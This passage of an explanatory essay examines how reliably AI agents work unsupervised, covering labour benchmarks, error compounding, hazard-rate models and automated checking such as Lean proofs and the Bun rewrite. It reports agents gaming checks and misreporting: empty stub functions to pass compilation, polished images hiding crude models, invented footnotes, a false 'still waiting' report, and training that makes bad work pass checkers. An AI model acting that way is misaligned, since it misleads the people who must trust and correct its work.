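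Novices can also gain more than experts from an equally reliable AI simply because they work more slowly. If the AI succeeds at a task 80% of the time and its work takes 20 minutes to check, the formula for supervised work gives a speedup of 3.2 times for a novice who needs three hours for the task and 1.9 times for an expert who needs one hour.

People are nevertheless starting to use AI in place of other people. The research organisation Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed American adults for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) and found that 20% had handed AI at least one task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. The contractor can lose work as a result, but the person who delegated the task still receives the result and can correct it.

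### The Remote Labor Index

Giving AI the contractor's whole job tests more directly whether it can replace the contractor. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, does this with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare that work with a paid professional's and count the project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

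When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent automated six projects, or 2.5%. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions fell below a professional standard and that 35.7% had incomplete or malformed files, such as truncated videos and empty folders. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 38 projects, or 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%.

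Some of this sixfold rise probably comes from better working conditions, not just better models. The newer agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second AI that criticised drafts until it approved them or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, mainly because it costs more to run. These are fair conditions for testing what an agent can do.

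The newer failures can be harder to spot than an empty folder. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model the picture supposedly showed was crude and misshapen, which a client would have noticed only by opening the model.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate this kind of inspection. It built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25%. Even if the judge passed every project that the humans did, about two-thirds of the work it approved was unacceptable. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help compare them. But a business that used it to replace human review would have sent clients mostly bad work.

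### The MIT worker evaluations

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research centre MIT FutureTech, tested a much broader range of work in less depth. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks involving text from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, all of them tasks on which GPT-4 had estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. They created realistic examples of these tasks, collected answers from a pool of 41 models, and asked people experienced in the job to score the answers from 1 to 9.

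A score of 7 or more counted as success, meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits as at least minimally sufficient. The models reached that score 60% of the time. They matched or beat an average worker 49.7% of the time and clearly beat one 27% of the time.

The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, they would succeed on most of the tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. However, their data end in 2025, so the forecast does not account for newer models.

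The estimates also shifted as the survey grew. In the first version, from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues used about 17,000 evaluations and estimated a 50% success rate on three-to-four-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024. The July version has more than 60,000 evaluations, and its figures imply a rate of about 58% for tasks of that length in the same quarter. The difference is about equal to a year of progress on the study's trend.

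The study found that a task ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall with task length. Agents couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some that would take a person hours.

The MIT success rates are far higher than those on the Remote Labor Index, only partly because the standard was lower. Half of the MIT answers were at least as good as an average worker's, which is roughly the standard freelance projects have to meet. The difference in tasks is probably a bigger reason. The MIT prompts included all the necessary information and asked for an answer of no more than 700 words. The models did not have to find files, use specialised software or ask a client questions.

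GPT-5.2's performance depended heavily on the choice of work. It matched industry experts on *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, but automated only 2.5% of the freelance projects.

### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over to AI three tasks that Epoch's staff do. AI had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, write an article about some survey data, and move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. Ho counted a result as a success only if he would use it in practice.

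All three attempts failed. The website worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Ho gave about forty comments on the article over two rounds and still felt it would be better to rewrite it from scratch. The agent that moved the finished article invented the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of succeeding at each task by the end of 2026, and expected that chance to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task.

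In October, Epoch published a larger test in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no human help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They regard this as a failure because Epoch would hand over a task only at 100%. Nor does the score mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A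 supervising researcher could have corrected the limit and kept the rest of the work, which might have saved a lot of time, but without supervision Epoch would have had a false result.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two newer models had not met the standard for employees either.

Epoch has also removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that AI can do keeps the test difficult but lowers the average score. If Epoch continues to do this, the score could stay near 65% while AI takes over more of the organisation's work.

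### What a forecaster can infer

A randomised trial of people with and without AI can show whether a particular group saved time with the tools available then. Repeating the trial with the same people and similar tasks makes it more useful, because a change in the result is then evidence about the tools. METR's data on returning developers come closest to this, and the change from 19% slower to 18% faster suggests real improvement despite the wide intervals. METR is considering assigning the tasks itself in future trials, so that developers can't withhold the ones where AI helps most. Those trials would still need an AI-alone group, as Chan and colleagues propose, to show how often AI succeeds without help.

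The MIT evaluations estimate how often AI succeeds without help, but only at giving a single answer after someone else has gathered the information. Forecasters can use them to compare occupations and follow broad progress. AI would probably succeed less often at a whole job, because an employee also has to work out what to do and find the material needed to do it.

Low scores on the freelance projects and Epoch's tasks are good evidence that the tested agents could not replace those workers at the time, but high scores would be weaker evidence that they could. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and similar tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a profession.

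The pace of improvement is harder to interpret than the scores. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. Over another period of the same length, it would reach 29% if it gained the same number of percentage points, almost 100% if it grew by the same factor, and about 58% if it followed an S-shaped curve of the kind that Mertens and colleagues use. The two scores fit all three curves equally well, so a forecaster needs some other reason to choose one, such as knowing what kinds of projects the agents still fail and why.

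## How errors accumulate over a long task

One bad draft in the editor's office does no harm to the next report. Within a single long job, though, later steps usually rely on earlier ones. Suppose an AI gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent of each other, and any mistake ruins the final result. It then completes n steps with probability

pⁿ.

If the AI succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it completes ten steps 90% of the time and a hundred steps 37% of the time. Half of all attempts fail by about the 69th step. At a 99.9% success rate per step, half fail by about the 693rd.

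Long unsupervised jobs therefore require very low error rates. To finish a thousand-step job without a mistake nine times out of ten, an AI can make only about one mistake in 9,500 steps.

The same arithmetic also makes small improvements very valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps, H, that an AI completes with probability s:

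H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the task length at which half of attempts succeed, from 69 steps to 138. Raising it from 99.5% to 99.75% doubles the length again. Each doubling needs half the improvement of the one before, so someone who watched only step accuracy might think progress was slowing while the task length was growing exponentially.

A supervisor keeps mistakes from accumulating. Suppose a job has a hundred steps, and the supervisor checks the work after every ten and has the AI redo any block that contains a mistake. If the AI gets each step right 99% of the time, she makes about eleven checks on average, compared with about ten if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Her workload would hardly change, but the AI's chance of finishing the whole job correctly without her would rise from 37% to 90%.

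### Real models on a very simple task

Sinha and colleagues tested how closely models follow the formula, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

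Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the conversation grew longer. Sinha and colleagues looked for another cause by editing the conversation history to include more or fewer wrong answers. The more wrong answers a model's past turns contained, the more mistakes it made later. They call this "self-conditioning". Larger models were still prone to it, but models trained to reason at length before answering were not.

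Such reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. If each addition were an independent step, GPT-5 would be about 99.99% accurate per step and Claude Sonnet 4 about 99.95%. The two models would score almost the same on a short test, though GPT-5 could handle a task five times as long.

These models are now old, and adding numbers is much simpler than office work. Sinha and colleagues say that improving on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs, where an agent has many possible actions and several plans may be correct.

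### A half-life for AI agents

Few real jobs come with a count of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measures task length in skilled-human time, as METR does. The *hazard rate* is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of a task, given none so far. Ord's model assumes that this rate is the same in every minute, which gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

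2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate. Setting the probability to 80% gives

t/T = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32,

so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The same calculation for 99% gives about 1/70. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds another "nine" of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in the failure rate, and makes the horizon about ten times shorter again.

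METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for a 50% success rate and 15 minutes for an 80% success rate. The second is about a quarter of the first, which Ord considers close enough to a third given the noise in the data.

The 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That delay is about four years if the 50% horizon doubles every seven months, as METR originally found, or two years if it doubles every four months.

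Ord takes the good fit of a constant hazard rate as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than agents' as tasks got longer. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at fixing earlier mistakes, or because the results average over people of different abilities.

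### When the hazard rate changes

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change over time. It adds a shape parameter, k, to the half-life formula:

2^(−(t/T)^k).

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If k is above 1, the rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has survived the start of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later minute. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall but no clear tendency towards a lower k.

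In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard rate probably falls. Whether it falls or stays constant matters for very short and very long tasks. For example, two agents could both have a 50% horizon of ten hours, one with a constant hazard rate and the other with a falling rate (k = 0.7).

| Task length | Success with a constant hazard rate | Success with k = 0.7 |
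|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 87% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 16% |

With a falling rate, the agent does better on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Its 99% horizon shrinks from about 1/70 of the 50% horizon to

(1/69)^(1/0.7) ≈ 1/420,

which here means from nearly nine minutes to about 85 seconds.

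This makes full autonomy harder to reach, because most jobs contain many short tasks that must almost never fail. If both agents did forty one-hour tasks a week with nobody checking, the one with the constant hazard rate would fail about three and the other about five. To complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent needs a 50% horizon of 69 hours if its hazard rate is constant, and about 420 hours if k is 0.7. Going from 69 to 420 hours takes about 2.6 doublings, or a year and a half if each doubling takes seven months.

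The data don't show which curve to use. The Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's log-logistic curve, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long. He concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart at very low failure rates.

### Long tasks and hard tasks

The falling hazard rate may also be an artifact of mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an AI meets equal numbers of each, and its hazard rate stays constant during any task. Its half-life is one hour on hard tasks and twenty hours on easy ones. Overall, it succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. If the overall hazard rate were also constant, it would succeed on 8% of eight-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds on 38%, nearly all of them easy. Anyone who fitted a single curve to these results would find a falling hazard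 rate, even though the rate doesn't fall during any task.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that under a standard model of varying difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 means only that k within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard rate in each task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard rate and mixed difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53.

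An employer who gives the AI tasks at random gets the same success rate whichever explanation is right. But if difficulty varies between tasks, an employer who can recognise the easy ones can get a much higher success rate by handing over only those. In the example above, the AI completes 97% of easy one-hour tasks. If the hazard rate instead fell in the same way in every task, there would be no easy ones to pick out.

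Repeated attempts can help separate the explanations. With a constant hazard rate, doing the same task twice is as risky as doing one task that is twice as long. Zhao compares how often an AI succeeds on both of two attempts with how often it succeeds on one attempt at tasks twice as long. Zhao found no clear sign of a falling hazard rate in METR's data with this method. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate. Results from the newer release were more mixed, and none of its strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

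Even this method assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic, giving the small open model Qwen3-8B a hundred chains, eight times each, at two lengths. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in only 72% when the same chain continued to 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer list of numbers in the instructions seemed to be the biggest single cause.

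A step that an AI can do reliably may become less reliable inside a longer job. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of the short task. A supervisor can do the same by confirming a halfway result and starting a new session from it. An AI working alone would need another way to know that the result was right. The experiment covers only two small models and one kind of arithmetic, so the size of the effect in office work is unknown.

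Mistakes may not need to accumulate at all for long tasks to fail more often. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests treating each attempt as a match between the agent and the task, with the task's length as a measure of its strength, much as a rating measures a chess player's. In the simplest version, the agent succeeds with probability

T / (T + t).

That gives a 33% success rate on tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon. It puts the 80% horizon at 1/4 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon at 1/99 of it. METR found almost exactly the same ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This account fits METR's data about as well as the chain of subtasks does, but in this account long tasks fail more often only because they are harder.

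A task's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI models. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. A model's time horizon can therefore grow tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow tenfold again, to five hours.

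The kind of work matters even more. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent could be ready to write a program alone and still be unable to fill in a web form reliably.

### Recovering from mistakes

Agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, but the compounding formula applies only when every mistake is fatal. If an agent repairs 90% of its errors, a 1% error rate per step has the effect of a 0.1% rate, and half of attempts have failed after about 693 steps instead of 69. Better recovery can therefore extend unsupervised work as much as better accuracy can.

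*When to Intervene? (2026)* examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18% where they recovered from only some, and 21% where they recovered from none. Leaving some errors unrepaired was about as bad as leaving them all, which roughly matches the formula's assumption. Task difficulty may explain part of the gap, because hard tasks both cause failures and make errors harder to repair.

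Agents also seemed to learn from fixing a mistake. They recovered from 76% of later errors in a run that were the same type as an earlier one, compared with 48% of errors of a different type.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on whether anything signals it. In *ASIWorld (2026)*, which tests agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered when they got explicit error messages, though often after much trial and error. Without such messages, they tended to forget details they had read earlier or leave out the last steps of a job.

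*Latent Failure, Distant Repair (2026)* studied agents that carry out long jobs across several computer applications. Most failures came from bad high-level decisions, which produce no error message, rather than slips such as clicking the wrong button. These decisions spread unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% were discovered only at the final step. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 resumed their own failing runs without hints, they rescued only 22% and 24% of them. These rates exclude mistakes the agents fixed early enough to succeed, because only runs that had already gone wrong were included.

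*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes one such failure. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

In one study, Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Half of the original mistakes appeared within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents act on such evidence overall.

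A person who checked the work a fifth of the way through could have caught about half of these faults.

### Errors that share a cause

An AI's mistakes are often not independent, so its accuracy per step isn't enough to predict how many whole jobs it will complete. Suppose an AI gets 90% of steps right on average, and each job has ten steps. If the mistakes are independent, it completes about 35% of jobs. If it instead misunderstands the instructions for one job in ten and gets every step of that job wrong, but makes no mistakes in the others, it completes 90%.

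Failures cluster on particular tasks. Nguyen and Fithian looked at METR's repeated runs, in which a model attempts the same task several times. If the runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Evidently, some tasks contain something that a particular model can or cannot do, whatever their length.

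Two AI systems might each write 70% of the office's reports acceptably. One always succeeds on the same seven kinds of report and always fails on the other three, while the other has a 70% chance with any report. If the editor checks everything, her uplift is 2 with either system. With the consistent system, she could learn which seven kinds to send out unread. With the inconsistent one, she would always have to check every report, though a second attempt might fix a bad draft.

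The two systems differ in pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all of k attempts. For three attempts, it is 70% for the consistent system and 34% for the other. *ReliabilityBench (2026)* notes that raising the single-attempt success rate to the power of k gives pass^k only if the attempts are independent.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses repeated runs to sort tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. These categories are more useful than an average success rate for deciding which tasks to hand over, because only the tasks the agent solves every time are candidates for unsupervised work.

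### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. Scores remained low for every model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where the settings allowed it, so much of the variation had other causes.

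Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. The study's consistency score also counts failing every time as consistent, which may make weak models look better than they are.

These low scores are compatible with the 83% unanimity in METR's data. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, so a large share are probably either very easy or out of reach for any one model. Inconsistency should be greatest near the limit of what a model can do, which is where a company would most like to know whether it can stop checking the model's work.

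Requiring a model to succeed repeatedly also shortens its time horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs. This was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the usual 50% horizon, which requires success on only one run. It would be four times shorter if runs were independent and the chance of failure per unit of task length were constant. The measured drop could be smaller because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

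Newer models still perform very differently on different kinds of task. *DMAIC-Bench (2026)* gave agents three attempts at data-analysis tasks in groups called "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "stop" tasks, whenever GPT-6 Astra succeeded once, it succeeded all three times. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got the same task right all three times. An agent's record on one kind of decision is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another, even within the same job.

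Three or five attempts are enough to expose an unreliable agent, but far too few to show that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails one time in twenty still has a 77% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

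## When software can do the checking

An AI that often fails can still work alone if a program catches its mistakes. Suppose the office replaces its editor with software that reads each draft and either accepts it or makes the AI start again. The AI gets a draft right with probability p. The checker passes every good draft and a fraction f of the bad ones.

On any attempt, the checker accepts a good draft with probability p and a bad one with probability (1 − p)f. If it accepts neither, the AI tries again with the same chances. The share of bad drafts among those that go out is therefore

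(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

If the checker wrongly passes 1% of bad work, the results are:

| AI success rate per attempt | Average attempts needed | Bad results among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

An AI that is wrong half the time can thus deliver work that is 99% right without supervision. But the same checker is not good enough for an AI that succeeds 1% of the time. That AI produces 99 bad drafts for every good one, and on average about one of the 99 gets through, so only about half of the work it delivers is right.

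For the same reason, the Center for AI Safety's AI judge approved mostly unacceptable work. It may have passed only about 12% of GPT-5.5's unacceptable projects, but those outnumbered the acceptable ones fifteen to one.

If f is zero, everything the checker accepts is correct, no matter how rarely the AI succeeds. An AI that succeeds once in a thousand attempts could work alone, as long as attempts are cheap.

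### When retrying goes wrong

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that an AI always succeeds on half of its tasks and never succeeds on the other half. Its average success rate is still 50%, but on the impossible tasks it keeps trying until the checker makes a mistake, which takes a hundred attempts on average. Half of the accepted results are then bad, rather than 1%. A limit of five attempts per task reduces the bad share to about 5%, but leaves nearly half of the tasks for a person to do. Real cases probably fall between this example and full independence, since METR's repeated runs show that models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

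A checker can also become less reliable without changing, because an AI trained on whether its work passes may learn to produce bad work that passes. Suppose this training raises f, the share of bad attempts that pass, from 1% to 20%, while p, the share of attempts that are good, stays at 50%. The share of accepted results that are bad rises from 1% to 17%. The checker also accepts 60% of attempts instead of about 50%, so anyone who watched only the pass rate would think the AI had improved.

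### Voting on a million small steps

When no program can check whether an answer is right, agreement between separate attempts can sometimes serve as the check. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. The player moves one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

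Their system, MAKER, asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. It collected answers for each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers happen to agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for its shorter answers. Without voting, it has essentially no chance of finishing, because errors compound. If a move needs a two-vote lead to be accepted, the chance is about 35%, and with a three-vote lead it is 99.9%. MAKER used a three-vote lead and solved the whole puzzle without an error.

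Voting doesn't help if the attempts share a mistake. MAKER threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

Few jobs can be split as finely as this puzzle. The instructions included a strategy for solving it, so the model never had to plan. It needed only the positions of the disks and the previous move to choose the next one, not a long history. Each step also had a single right answer, so a program could count votes by looking for exact matches. That wouldn't work for reports, because two good ones would almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that even in this puzzle, the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number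 of moves in each piece, because longer sequences seldom match exactly.

The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can also solve the puzzle. Still, a small, fallible model completed a million-step job without human correction. An AI's longest unsupervised run therefore reflects the structure of the job as well as the AI's skill.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics comes closest to having a checker with an f of zero. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how often prime numbers occur. He had found the proof with Claude. It has 17 million lines, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic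 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis exactly as it is stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran four further checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

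None of this required anyone to understand the argument or to trust Claude or Alpöge. Rubinstein was also writing a guide to the proof for human readers. By 22 November the guide had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

Even Lean's f is not exactly zero. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the core program that checks proofs. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug, according to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Release notes from Lean (2026) say that an outside checker called nanoda didn't have this bug but had a different one, and that Kumar showed how a single false proof could exploit both at once. Using two checkers therefore gives less protection than it seems to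 if someone is trying to fool both.

In September the security company Trail of Bits found another flaw and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the flaw was outside the kernel and that the trick shows up in a proof's list of axioms (unproved assumptions). Rubinstein checked that list for the Riemann proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

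People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.)

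For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, so nobody had to read 17 million lines of code to know what they proved. Other theorems need more human work. One recent Lean proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and according to Xena, nobody was known to claim to have checked all the important ones.

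People also helped to find the Riemann proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof without these months of guidance. That may be true of this problem, but AI has needed much less help with others. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites a report that most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. Lean checks a proof the same way no matter how much help the AI had. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence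 that software can replace human checkers in mathematics, but only weak evidence that AI can direct a months-long project by itself.

### The Bun rewrite

Most software has no formal proof that it works, but it often has tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, his popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun.

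The original had 535,496 lines of code. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral source. But Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Sumner estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers a year by hand, which implies an enormous uplift. He also says that his team would never have spent that year on it. That makes the rewrite a Cadillac task by METR's definition, so the uplift in value was smaller.

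Bun already had a test suite with more than a million assertions, each of which compares something the program does with what it should do. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on either version of Bun. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code, two looked for faults in it and another applied the corrections. The copies first fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling, then worked through the failing tests. In the two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

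Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the instructions and let Claude redo the work. For example, when copies of Claude began to interfere with each other's files, he banned the commands responsible.

More worryingly, when Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but didn't do the job. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject such workarounds, and a few hours later the workarounds had stopped. Before merging the new code, he also made sure the tests were running and that Claude had not arranged to skip them.

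The new version passed every test but introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One such line worked in the debugging version but disappeared from the release version, which broke a feature that updates web pages as a programmer edits them. Another fault cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

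The tests could catch only problems that someone had thought to test for, and they couldn't show that the code was secure or easy to maintain. Sumner's team has since run 11 rounds of AI security review. The team also continuously runs a program that feeds Bun unusual inputs and sends any bugs it finds to Claude, though people still review Claude's fixes.

New software would be harder to check than a translation, because no old version defines the right behaviour. Somebody has to decide what the program should do and write tests for it. If the same AI writes both the program and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

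### What makes work checkable

Software can replace a human checker most easily when it has a clear standard to apply. Lean has one for any theorem that people have stated correctly, and Bun's tests supplied one for the behaviour they covered. Software has more trouble with judgments, such as whether a report's argument is persuasive.

Fast feedback matters too, because it lets the AI correct a mistake before more work depends on it. A compiler can report an error within minutes, but a company may wait years to learn whether its strategy was good.

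Failed attempts must also do little harm, especially if the AI usually fails. An AI can retry a failed proof and lose only computing time, but a failed negotiation may lose the client. A rocket launch has a very clear standard for success, but nobody would let an AI learn to launch rockets by trial and error.

Finally, some mistakes will get past any realistic checker, so it helps if people can reverse them. Sumner merged the new version of Bun before officially releasing it, and users could stay on the old one. A law firm can't withdraw a court filing so easily once the judge has read it.

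Many jobs have these features only in part. Software could have looked up every citation in the Sullivan & Cromwell motion before the firm filed it and made the AI replace any that didn't exist. Checking whether the real cases supported the firm's argument would have been much harder for software.

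## Time horizons as a measure of what agents can do alone

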